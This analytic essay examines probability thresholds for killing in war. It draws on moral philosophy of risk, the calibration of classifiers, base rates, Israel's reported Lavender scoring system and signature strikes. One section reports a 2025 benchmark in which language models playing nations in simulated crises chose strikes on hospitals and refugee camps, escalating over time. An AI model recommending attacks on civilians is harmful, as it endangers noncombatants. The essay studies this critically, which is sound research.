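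Ferzan also objects to the extra weight, above the minimum, that Haque gives to killing. She calls it double-counting, and says that even if it were not, it should count for little where combatants owe each other associative duties, which arise from a relationship. A soldier has a stronger duty to save a comrade than a stranger would. If she is right, the column with a weight of 10 sets the threshold too high for a soldier protecting his own unit. The right weight would then depend on who was using the program, and two users might need different thresholds for the same target.

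### Lazar's case for decision theory

Lazar (2018) concludes in *In dubious battle* that a probability threshold for killing, modelled on proof beyond reasonable doubt, faces "insurmountable obstacles". Such a threshold would permit killing only when the chance of killing an innocent person is small enough, which seems a natural way to handle doubt if killing the innocent is a special kind of wrong. Lazar thinks deontologists would do better to place their moral constraints inside decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice under uncertainty. He says in *Duty and Doubt* that they have been slow to do so because its standard methods look like consequentialist reasoning, which judges acts by their results.

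The resemblance is partly superficial. In decision theory, an outcome's "utility" can express the strength of the moral reasons for or against an act, including reasons against killing that don't depend on totals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes several ways of doing this. If a theory says that one may kill an innocent person only to save 1,000 others, killing can be counted as 1,000 times as bad as letting one person die. This ratio is again the weight, and the moral theory explains its size.

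An absolute ban on killing the innocent is harder to represent. If it ranked above every other consideration, the crew would have to minimise the chance of a wrongful killing and could almost never fire. Lazar and Lee-Stronach proposed capping the total value of saving lives. Suppose saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, while killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. Then nobody may knowingly kill an innocent person to save others, but some risk of doing so is still acceptable. In the threshold formula, B is at most 100 and L is 1,000, so t can never fall below 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91. The cap therefore produces a minimum threshold like Haque's, which doesn't have to be added separately. The drawback is that further lives count for almost nothing near the cap, so a soldier who could save 5,000 people would have hardly more reason to shoot than one who could save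 500.

*Risky Killing* (Lazar, 2017) adds a further complication by arguing that how wrong a mistaken killing is, even in hindsight, depends partly on how likely the mistake was. In one pair of cases, a demolition worker, Allie, believes that a sniper is shooting into a crowd. In the first case, she hears on the radio that the shots come from her building, checks through a telescope, and is 99% sure that the man on the building is the sniper. In the second, she has no telescope, does not know where the shots come from, and is only 20% sure. In both cases she blows up the building and kills the man, who turns out to have been innocent and carrying a camera. Lazar holds that she wronged him more gravely in the second case.

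His reasons are respect and security. Someone who proceeds despite a high chance of killing an innocent person shows how little that person's life counts in her decision. Rearranging the threshold formula shows how little. By acting at p, Allie commits herself to the view that L is at most p/(1 − p) times B. An innocent life can then be worth up to 99 times the benefit of stopping the sniper if she acts at 0.99, but at most a quarter of that benefit if she acts at 0.2. On security, he argues that people are safe only if others would refrain from harming them across a range of circumstances, and someone willing to kill at 0.2 leaves her victim's survival much more to luck.

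Both inferences are easier for a weapon than for Allie because the weapon's threshold is written down. Developers who set t at 0.8 accept an L of up to four times B in every case that just meets the threshold, and the program will attack in all of those cases.

Lazar also thinks that when the doubt concerns the victim's innocence, the wrongness of killing rises at an increasing rate as innocence becomes more likely. L then depends on p. Suppose, for illustration, that L = 1 + 12(1 − p)², so that it is near 1 when the attacker is almost sure the person is a combatant and reaches 13 when the person is certainly a civilian. If B is 4, the threshold is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for a constant L of 1. If B is 40, the threshold is about 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the constant. The curve protects probable civilians much better than the constant does, but without a ceiling on B it still sets no absolute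 minimum for the probability required.

This creates a technical difficulty for Lazar's larger project, because the value of an outcome here depends on how likely it was, and in orthodox decision theory it does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar accepts that the theory needs substantial changes before deontologists can use it, while other philosophers see problems like this as a reason to abandon it.

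Parry (2020), in a review titled *Seth Lazar, Sparing Civilians*, objects to the principle itself. In Parry's example, two gunmen are each about to kill an innocent person they suspect of being a killer. The first gunman's evidence makes his victim's guilt 80% likely, and the second's only 20%. A bystander who knows that both victims are innocent can save just one. If killing on weaker evidence is the graver wrong, she has more reason to save the second gunman's victim, but Parry thinks she should toss a coin. Lazar could reply that the probability matters only to the person doing the killing. But then, as Parry notes, the principle would give lawmakers less reason to protect civilians, because lawmakers are third parties too. The objection seems sound, but it only counts against a claim about how wrong a killing was in light of all the facts, not against the more modest claim that an attacker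 should demand a high p before firing.

Lazar measures disrespect by the probability that the killer sincerely and sanely holds, even if it is mistaken. A soldier who sincerely accepts a wrong figure of 0.99 from a program would therefore show no more disrespect than one whose 0.99 was sound. The soldier may have done wrong by failing to check the figure, but that is a separate fault, which a threshold on p does not prevent.

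Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects the arithmetic altogether. He argues that multiplying a probability by a value makes sense for someone trying to produce as much of that value as possible, but moral prohibitions apply to what people intentionally do, and risk changes what a person is doing. In his example, a driver could save time by crossing farmland where children he cannot see may be playing. Crossing is wrong while children often play there, even if the truck is full of food for a famine. During the harvest, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away, the driver may be required to cross.

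On this view, a sliding threshold like Haque's makes the same mistake, because it sets a probability against the seriousness of a wrong. In the road example, shooting at an unidentified man is a different kind of act from shooting at an identified enemy who could conceivably be someone else, and no calculation with L and B turns the first into the second. Tenenbaum concedes, however, that whether an act is permissible sometimes depends on how likely it is to succeed. The answer changes at some point between the school holidays and the harvest, and that point would have to be specified in a program.

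### Ten attacks at 0.95

A threshold that works for one attack can allow a large risk of error across several. Suppose t is 0.95 and a force attacks ten different people, each with a p of exactly 0.95, so that every attack meets the standard. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten people are lawful targets is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that the force has killed at least one civilian, which rises to about 99.4% after 100 such attacks.

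Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in 2006 with a case about two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop them only by shooting them. Each skier might be a murderer, whom the marksman may shoot, or oblivious and therefore innocent, in which case an absolute rule forbids the shooting. For each skier, the probability of innocence is just below the permitted risk, but the probability that at least one of them is innocent is above it. The marksman is therefore permitted to shoot each skier but not to shoot both.

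He could reply that morality assesses each shot separately. But suppose he has one bullet and can hit both skiers with it. The rule forbids that shot because it exceeds the permitted risk, yet it would allow him to fire two bullets with the same result. Likewise, a commander could make a forbidden strike on two houses permissible by using two missiles instead of one.

Another option is to apply the threshold to the whole series. To have a 0.95 chance that all ten targets are lawful, each attack would need a p of about 0.995, and for 100 attacks about 0.9995. Someone would then have to decide which attacks belong together, whether those of one crew in one night or those of every unit using the same program throughout a war. The tenth crew's permission to fire would depend on what nine other crews had done, even if its own evidence were excellent.

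Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) suggested counting risk separately for each person who might be wronged. Each of the ten people faces a 0.05 chance of wrongful death, which is within the limit, so the force may carry out all ten attacks. This fits the idea that a right belongs to an individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections. The first is that the same person can face the risk repeatedly. If a farmer uses the road every evening, and each evening there is an independent 1% chance that a crew will mistake him for a fighter and kill him, his chance of dying this way passes one half after about 70 evenings. The second, from Michael Huemer, is that the proposal allows many risks just under the limit but not a single risk just over it. With t at 0.95, it would permit 100 attacks at a probability of 0.951, which would kill about five civilians on average, and forbid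 one attack at 0.949.

The cost-based formula avoids the inconsistency because expected values can be added together. If B is 1 and L is 9, t is 0.9. At a p of 0.95, each attack has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. Ten attacks have an expected value of 5, whether the force makes them one at a time or all at once. This is an advantage over a fixed limit on risk, and a good reason to share Lazar's preference for decision theory. The addition works even if the errors aren't independent. If one flaw in a program made all ten identifications wrong together, the chance of killing no civilians would rise to 0.95, but the force would still kill half a civilian on average.

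Keeping that advantage means giving up the ceiling on B. Suppose again that saving lives has a value of at most 100 and killing an innocent person has a cost of 1,000, and that each of ten attacks would save so many people that it alone comes close to the ceiling. Each attack has an expected gain of almost 95 and an expected cost of 50, so it passes. But the ten together can gain no more than 100, while their expected cost is 500. The formula therefore permits each attack but not the series, as with the skiers. A formula of this kind can have either additive values or a guaranteed minimum that follows from the values themselves, but it is hard to see how it could have both. Adding a floor separately, as Haque does, at least makes the minimum explicit, but Haque then has to answer the question about one bullet and two.

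None of this prevents civilian deaths. Any army that fights will eventually kill someone by mistake, just as any large system of criminal courts will convict someone innocent. The 0.60 figure therefore doesn't refute the use of a threshold, as critics sometimes suppose it does, but it does show that approving an attack and approving a policy are different decisions. An officer who approves a threshold of 0.95 should expect 50 wrongful deaths in 1,000 attacks that just meet it, even though no single crew will ever face a choice involving that many expected deaths.

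### Where the numbers would come from

The formula is easy to derive because it assumes B and L are known. Estimating B means predicting what the target would have done if he had lived. That is sometimes possible for a man running towards a post with a grenade. For an insurgent commander, the prediction depends on whether a deputy will replace him, what attacks he was planning and how many would have succeeded. The people best placed to estimate B belong to the side that wants to attack, and a higher B always lowers the threshold. If L is 10, an analyst who raises B from 1 to 10 lowers t from 0.91 to 0.5 without learning anything about who the person is.

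Schmitt and Schauss think a competent commander generally has a sense of how important a target is. That may be enough for a person weighing one attack. A program would need something like a table of figures for types of target, and the table would be least reliable in the unusual cases where judgment matters most.

L and its weight are moral judgments. Nobody can determine from data whether killing an innocent person is twice or 1,000 times as bad as failing to save one. Developers could try to infer the ratio from strikes that commanders approved in the past, by running the formula backwards as in Allie's case. But approval at 0.8 shows only that the commander treated L as no more than four times B, not that he was right to do so. If developers trained a system on such decisions, including the Razzo strike, the force's past carelessness would become the standard for its future strikes.

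A government could set the ratio openly, as governments do when they decide how much to spend on preventing a road death. But the comparison fails in one respect, because drivers and pedestrians share the benefits of roads and most of them can vote. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Lara Buchak argues that decisions affecting people should follow those people's own attitudes to risk. The farmer on the road had no say in the threshold, and nobody has asked him whether he accepts a 5% chance of error.

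He might still have reason to accept the threshold. Suppose the strikes add 1 in 2,000 to his yearly chance of dying but also cut it by 1 in 500 by stopping insurgent bombs in his market. The policy then lowers his overall risk. Philosophers who ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule in advance could defend the threshold to him on those grounds. It would be much harder to defend to his family after a crew had killed him, as philosophers who ask the question after the fact would have to do. If the strikes protect only foreign soldiers at the post, even the defence in advance fails, because he bears the risk and gets nothing for it.

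## What a model's confidence score means

The threshold rule needs a value for p, the probability that the person is a lawful target. Developers may want to use a classifier's score because it is already a number between 0 and 1, but the way a classifier computes its score doesn't guarantee that it matches this probability. If t is 0.9 and the score is 0.95, the program attacks, which would be reasonable only if about 95% of the people given that score were lawful targets.

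### How a classifier computes its score

Suppose the drone's classifier sorts long objects into rifles, hoes and sticks. Its neural network uses the pixels to compute a raw number, or logit, for each category. The softmax function then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total to get that category's score. If the logits are 5 for rifle, 2 for hoe and 0 for stick, the powers are about 148.4, 7.4 and 1.0, and the score for rifle is 148.4/156.8, or 0.95.

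Softmax turns any three numbers into scores that add up to 1, so that total is not evidence that the scores are probabilities. If the man is carrying a fishing rod, the classifier still divides the total among rifle, hoe and stick, and rifle may get most of it.

Training ties the scores only loosely to correct answers. A training program adjusts the network to raise the score of the right category in each labelled example. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that a large network can come to classify nearly all its training examples correctly, and that the program can then still improve its result by pushing the scores closer to 1. In one of the paper's experiments, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% during a stage of training in which the scores became less accurate as estimates of how often the network was right.

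### Comparing scores with results

A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is correct. It should be right in 80% of the cases that score 0.8. In symbols, P(correct | score = s) = s for every value of s.

To test this, researchers take examples whose answers they know, sort them into bands by score, and compare the average score in each band with the share of correct answers. Here are invented results for 1,000 images:

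| Score band | Images | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 450 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.12 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives more weight to bands with more images. Here it is 0.11. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the largest gap, which is 0.13.

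A program with a threshold of 0.9 would attack only when the score fell in the top band. The scores in that band imply about 18 mistakes in 450 images, but the classifier made 72.

A model can be well calibrated without being useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) points out that a model that gives the base rate for every case is calibrated. In a district where 2% of adults are fighters, a program could assign 0.02 to every adult and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing fighters from anyone else.

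Scores that are calibrated across a population can also be miscalibrated for groups within it. Suppose a program gives a score of 0.9 to 500 townspeople and 500 herders, and is right about 99% of the townspeople and 81% of the herders. Its scores are calibrated over the 1,000 people, but its error rate is 19 times as high for herders as for townspeople. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study of lending and criminal reoffending, warns that calibration can fail within groups in this way and that developers rarely test for it.

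### Familiar and unfamiliar images

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. Guo and colleagues showed that the larger networks of 2017 often did not. One network with 110 layers, which sorted small photographs into 100 categories, had an expected calibration error of 16.53%, mostly from overconfidence. The models they tested typically had errors between 4% and 10%. Calibration got worse as networks grew and as developers relied less on techniques that restrain training, though Guo and colleagues did not claim that these changes caused the decline.

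They also found a remedy that takes little computation. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, T, before softmax. In the rifle example, a T of 2 lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.77 and leaves rifle as the top category. Developers choose T by testing the network on labelled images kept out of training. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%.

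*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers at the time were among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that a still newer generation tended to be underconfident on images like those in its training data. One of these newer models, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of images correctly but had a calibration error of 0.094, while an older model with 81.8% accuracy had an error of 0.038.

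Underconfidence helped when the images were degraded. Hekler and colleagues tested the models on 95 artificially degraded versions of a standard photograph collection. As the degradation got worse, the newer models made more mistakes but their calibration error fell. Degrading an image tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, and these models had started with too little confidence. Temperature scaling removed that initial underconfidence. At the two most severe levels, one recalibrated model did worse than it had without recalibration.

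Aerial images are closer to what a drone crew would use. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial datasets, with tasks such as identifying types of land. On clear images, the models were right 84% of the time on average and had a calibration error of about 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34% with simulated cloud at the third of five severity levels, and to 15% at the highest. Their confidence scores fell much less, so calibration errors at the highest level ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Sensor noise degraded the results more than cloud did, while blur from a moving camera degraded them less.

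At the middle level of cloud, models trained on satellite or aerial images were worse calibrated than those trained on ordinary photographs, with an average calibration error of 0.40 compared with 0.24. A model's calibration rank on clear images also gave almost no indication of its rank under cloud. A defence ministry that chose the best-calibrated model in a clear-weather test could easily end up with one of the worst calibrated under cloud.

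These two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, degraded images raised confidence relative to accuracy, but the newer models in Hekler and colleagues' tests started out underconfident. Lehmann and colleagues trained only a small final part of each network, so a fully trained military system might do better. Their worst simulated cloud also covers the whole image. Neither study tested whether a model could tell fighters from civilians, and Hekler and colleagues found that results from web photographs transferred poorly even to medical images.

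### One million adults

Even a system that rarely makes mistakes about civilians can flag more civilians than fighters. Suppose a program screens one million adults, of whom 2%, or 20,000, are fighters. It flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, which combines the base rate with the evidence, the probability that a flagged person is a fighter is

P(fighter | flag) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.27

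| | 5% of others flagged | 0.1% of others flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Others flagged | 49,000 | 980 |
| Total flagged | 67,000 | 18,980 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 27% | 95% |

The program wrongly flags only one civilian in 20, but there are 49 civilians for every fighter, so most of the people it flags are civilians. If that error rate were cut from 5% to 0.1%, about 95% of the people flagged would be fighters. The program would still miss 2,000 fighters.

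A developer could describe the first program as "90% accurate" because it finds 90% of the fighters. The phrase could also mean that 90% of all its classifications are correct. The program in fact classifies about 94.9% of the million adults correctly, even though nearly three-quarters of the people it flags are not fighters. A program that flagged nobody would classify about 98% correctly. An attacker needs to know how many of the flagged people are fighters, and "90% accurate" may not refer to that. Journalists have reported an accuracy figure of this kind for Lavender, an Israeli database. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) says that Lavender ranks people by a risk score.

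A calibrated score also depends on the base rate. Suppose developers calibrate a program on people stopped near a front line, half of whom are fighters. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the person is a fighter. If the force then uses the program in a district where only 2% of adults are fighters, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 49, or a probability of about 0.28. This assumes that fighters produce the same pattern of sensor data in both places, and that civilians do too.

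Programmers can make the correction if they know the new base rate, but the share of fighters in a district is usually an intelligence estimate. If the true figure were 1% instead of 2%, the probability would be 0.16. An analyst's guess about the district can therefore change the result as much as the evidence about the individual does.

### What war adds

A classifier trained on data from before a war may treat wartime changes as signs of military activity. Smoke, damaged buildings and a new season alter the images. People also behave differently under bombardment, and civilians may travel at night to avoid fighting or carry tools salvaged from their homes.

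Training sets may also be smaller than they sound. Wood and colleagues discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose target-recognition software learned from more than 800,000 frames. Played as film, these would last about 3.7 to 9.3 hours. The comparison is a little unfair because developers probably chose the frames carefully, as Wood and colleagues acknowledge. The variety of weather, ground and vehicles in the frames matters more than the number of frames, so a thousand varied images can be more useful than an hour of footage of one tank.

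Deception makes errors less random than cloud cover does, because an enemy can learn which features a classifier relies on and avoid them. If half of the 18,000 fighters whom the program used to flag change their habits, it flags only 9,000 fighters but still flags 49,000 other people, so the share of fighters among those flagged falls from 27% to about 16%. Test results from before the change would not reflect this drop, and the civilians who still have the suspicious features would bear more of the risk.

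It is also hard to find out how often the program was right. After an air strike, the attackers may never reach the site, and a dead person without a uniform is difficult to identify. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes, and 20 of them kill someone it mistook for a fighter. Investigators examine ten of the strikes and confirm two mistakes. If the force counts only confirmed mistakes, it will report an error rate of 2%, although investigators found mistakes in 20% of the strikes they examined. Usually no one checks the people the program did not flag either, so the number of fighters it missed is unknown.

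Sargeant and colleagues describe a related problem with predictions about borrowers and offenders. When the model makes its prediction, the event has not happened and may never happen. A bank can wait to see whether the people it lends to repay. But if a targeting program predicts that a man will attack soldiers and the force kills him first, nobody can learn whether the prediction was right.

The labels may depend on a disputed definition. Suppose analysts label 20,000 people as fighters, but 8,000 of them are recruiters, financiers and cooks who never fight. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, those 8,000 would be civilians. The better of the two programs above flags 18,980 people, and 95% of them are fighters by the analysts' labels. If the program finds the 8,000 as reliably as the other 12,000, only about 10,800 of the people it flags, or 57%, are fighters under the ICRC's definition. The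 program's scores are the same in both cases, and recalibrating them against the analysts' labels would not reveal the difference.

### Uncertainty that more data can and cannot reduce

Machine-learning researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what a model has learned, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing it predicts. If the classifier was trained on few images taken at dusk, its uncertainty about the man on the road is epistemic, and training it on more images of people at dusk should reduce it.

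More training images will not help if a rifle and a hoe produce the same few pixels at that distance. If six out of ten people who look exactly like this on the camera are carrying rifles, the most accurate score possible is 0.6, however many images the developers have. A better camera or a patrol could still settle the matter by providing a different kind of evidence. But if a villager has not yet decided whether to join the insurgents tomorrow, any prediction about what he will do is uncertain, however closely a drone watches him.

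A single score does not show which kind of uncertainty produced it. A 0.6 may come from thousands of similar training images that were divided 60 to 40, or from an image unlike any of them. The difference matters for Haque's requirement that evidence be substantial and affects what the crew should do next. Developers can get some indication of which kind it is by training several networks separately and comparing their scores. If five networks all score the image near 0.6, the image is probably ambiguous. If they give 0.95, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.15, the average is still 0.6, but the disagreement suggests that the networks lack relevant training data. However, networks with the same gap in their data may agree and all be wrong.

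Neither kind of uncertainty covers disagreement over whether a recruiter counts as a fighter. Someone who knew everything the recruiter had done would still have to decide which definition of "fighter" to use.

### Language models and the 2025 benchmark

Armed forces are also testing large language models, which generate text and can combine reports, propose plans and recommend targets. One American prototype, Thunderforge, is meant to draft operational plans and orders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) introduces a benchmark for comparing how such models choose targets in a simulated conflict.

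In each simulation, one language model played all six unnamed countries in a crisis over 14 turns. On every turn, each country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to bombing. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. A separate model summarised the results before the next turn. Drinkall tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in 30 simulations each, with the crisis set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

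| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Average civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Average dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 were the only two models that differed statistically significantly in the number of civilian strikes. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 were both significantly less likely than LLaMA-3.1 to attack at least one civilian target in a simulation. The models did not differ clearly on dual-use strikes, and the region had little consistent effect.

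Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target a fixed casualty value, based on three past attacks on similar places. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models moved towards more harmful targets as the crisis went on.

Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions. If each country used all three of its actions on every turn, a simulation contained 252 actions. Choosing at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes, compared with 3.47 for LLaMA-3.1, though a legal adviser would expect none. Drinkall notes that the models may have been more aggressive because half the options on the menu were strikes, and the benchmark has no human players for comparison. The three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

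The benchmark concerns attacks on places, not on individuals, and it does not test whether a model can recognise a target. The menu already labelled hospitals as hospitals, so the models' failure was not one of calibration. A model could correctly judge that a building was a civilian hospital and still recommend bombing it, so a targeting system would need separate tests of its recognition and its recommendations.

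Drinkall did not ask the models how confident they were. Developers could get a confidence score in two ways. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, so if the question is "Is this man a fighter?", developers can read off the probability of "yes". They can also ask the model to state its confidence, and it then generates a figure such as "95%" the same way it generates any other word. The two scores may differ for the same man, and neither measures how often the model has been right about similar people.

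Developers would have to check either figure against known answers, as they do for an image classifier. They can do this for a question such as whether a telephone belongs to a certain person. It is much harder when the model recommends a strike because, as Drinkall observes, strategic decisions rarely have a single right answer. Developers have no clear set of correct cases for checking a stated confidence of 95% that a strike is proportionate.

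### What engineers can do about it

Engineers have methods for dealing with these problems, but each works only under certain conditions. Recalibration works well if the labelled examples resemble the cases in which the force will use the program, but it may achieve nothing otherwise. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling on clear images left the calibration error of the satellite-trained models under cloud at 0.40.

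Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under real changes, such as new medical scanners and new locations. Calibration held up best when they started from large models trained on broad collections of images and then averaged several models. For a single model, it also helped to include a few unrelated images in the recalibration set, which trained the calibrator to lower the scores of unfamiliar inputs. These gains often came with worse calibration on familiar images, so developers have to decide which conditions matter more.

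Another method sets a limit on the error rate. With conformal prediction, developers choose a target such as 95%, and the program returns a set of categories that will contain the right one in at least 95% of cases. For an unclear image, the set might be "rifle or hoe". The method works with any classifier, but the guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. The guarantee is also an average over all cases. In the example of one million adults, the first program classified 94.9% of people correctly, but most of its flags were wrong. A 95% guarantee would permit almost the same result.

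An upper limit on how often the program flags civilians as fighters would be more useful. If it flags none of about 3,000 civilians chosen at random, its developers can be 95% confident that it flags fewer than 0.1% of civilians. Civilians are easier to find and verify than fighters, so such a test may be realistic. It would have to include people who are easily mistaken for fighters, such as armed shepherds, and its result would apply only to the district and conditions of the test.

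Developers can also have a program abstain when its confidence is low. In a lending system, this passes the case to a loan officer. Sargeant and colleagues point out that the officer may be no better than the model at predicting the future. They suggest showing the prediction with a warning instead, but are unsure whether this improves decisions. A targeting program can abstain more safely by not attacking, which is also what the legal presumption of civilian status requires when there is doubt.

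However, abstention cannot catch a mistake with a high score. When Lehmann and colleagues had models set aside the 10% of images on which they were least confident, accuracy improved on clear images, but the benefit disappeared as the images got worse. On average, at least one in ten predictions on the degraded images was wrong but scored above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would not have caught it. Lehmann and colleagues think it may work better to ignore the score and measure how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of its training images. It is not yet known whether this leads to better-calibrated predictions.

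All these methods need fresh cases with reliable labels. An armed force could get some without attacking anyone by sending patrols to check a random sample of the people a program has scored. If the patrols checked 200 people with scores around 0.95 and found 120 fighters, the force would know to treat such a score as a roughly 60% chance that the person is a fighter. But armed forces often rely on drones where they cannot safely send patrols, so the scores may be hardest to check there.

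## Group statistics and evidence about the individual

Even if engineers solved all these problems, so that 95 of every 100 people with a score of 0.95 were fighters, some philosophers and lawyers would object to killing a man because of that score. They argue that an attacker needs evidence about the man himself, but the score may depend almost entirely on facts about people who resemble him.

### Ten tickets and 1,000 spectators

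Philosophers of law call this difficulty the proof paradox. In a case adapted from L. Jonathan Cohen (1977), 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only ten paid and the other 990 climbed the fence. The organisers pick one spectator at random and sue him for the price of a ticket. They have no witness, and nobody kept a ticket stub. The probability that he climbed the fence is 0.99, and civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Most people nevertheless feel that he should not have to pay. If the figures were enough to hold him liable, they would be enough to hold all 1,000 spectators liable, including the ten who paid. Yet a court might well accept the word of one witness who says she saw him on the fence, even if witnesses like her are wrong one time in ten.

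Suppose an insurgent camp holds 1,000 men, of whom 990 are fighters and ten are labourers the fighters have abducted. A drone crew finds one of the men walking alone and knows only that he came from the camp. The probability that he is a fighter is 0.99, which would satisfy almost any threshold.

Judith Thomson argued in 1986 that courts need individualised evidence, which has the right kind of causal connection to the fact it supports. The witness reports a man on the fence because he was on it, and footage of a man firing a mortar exists because he fired it. The ticket count has no such connection to whether a particular spectator paid. But "the right kind" is hard to define. A gatecrasher is in the stands because he climbed the fence, and a fighter is in the camp because he joined the insurgents, so their presence is also causally connected to what they did. It still doesn't distinguish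 them from a paying spectator or an abducted labourer, who would have ended up in the same place.

In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a test that addresses this more directly. Evidence is sensitive if the accuser would probably not have had it had the accusation been false. The attendance figures are not sensitive, because if the spectator had paid, the organisers would have counted eleven tickets instead of ten and sued him anyway. The witness's testimony is sensitive, because the witness would probably not have said that the spectator climbed the fence if he hadn't. Enoch and his co-authors connect this to incentives, since if courts relied on attendance figures, buying a ticket would protect nobody from being sued.

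Martin Smith argues that evidence should make an error abnormal, so that a mistake would need a special explanation. If the witness is wrong, she must have lied, or the light was bad, or the man has a twin. No such explanation is needed if the spectator turns out to have paid, since ten people did.

On all three accounts, the crew lacks the right kind of evidence against the man from the camp. It is less clear whether that forbids the attack. A court that wrongly finds a gatecrasher not liable costs the organisers the price of a ticket, but a fighter the crew spares may go on to kill someone. Courts also blame the people they find liable, while a soldier can lawfully shoot an enemy without blaming him. The argument about incentives applies best to targeting. If attackers act on statistics about a group, its civilian members can't make themselves safer by staying out of the fighting.

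### Signature strikes

American drone crews have acted on evidence about groups. In a signature strike, as Article 36 describes it, the attacker selects groups of men with characteristics associated with terrorist activity, without knowing who they are. The United States used such strikes in Pakistan and Yemen alongside "personality strikes" on known individuals, and people rather than software made the decisions.

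The evidence behind these strikes could vary widely. Men loading a mortar would pass all three tests even if nobody learned their names, but men of fighting age gathering in a district where insurgents operate would pass none, because the farmers who live there also gather. In a 2019 policy note for Article 36, the legal researcher Maya Brehm reports objections that the categories used in signature strikes match the legal definitions poorly and that attackers act on too little evidence that the men showed the signature. Categories based on age and sex also leave civilian men with less protection than civilian women.

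### How Lavender scored people

The Lavender system applied this kind of reasoning to almost everyone in Gaza, according to *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. The investigation's main sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI tools for finding targets.

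The officers said that in earlier wars, analysts compiled individual files on a few dozen senior commanders. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. It hadn't routinely tracked the junior members, so it needed a faster way to find them.

Lavender used mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, searched for those characteristics in everyone else, and gave nearly every person a rating from 1 to 100. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. His examples of incriminating features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

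Human Rights Watch (2024) identified the likely method, positive-unlabelled learning, from a 2023 presentation by the unit's head of AI. It had no access to the program and thinks he may have been describing a different tool built on the same technology. The method starts with people whom analysts have labelled as members. Everyone else is unlabelled, and this group includes both civilians and undiscovered members.

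In a simple version, the program estimates g, the probability that a person with certain features is on the list of known members. If the known members are a random sample of all members and make up a share c of them, then

P(member | features) = g / c

Suppose g is 0.2 for a particular man. If analysts have identified a quarter of all members, the probability that he is a member is 0.8. If they have identified 40%, it is 0.5. Analysts cannot calculate this fraction, c, from the list alone, because nobody has counted the undiscovered members. The random-sample assumption is also doubtful here. If Israel had mostly tracked senior members, the program would have learned what a commander's telephone records look like, which may not help it distinguish a junior fighter from a policeman who calls the same people.

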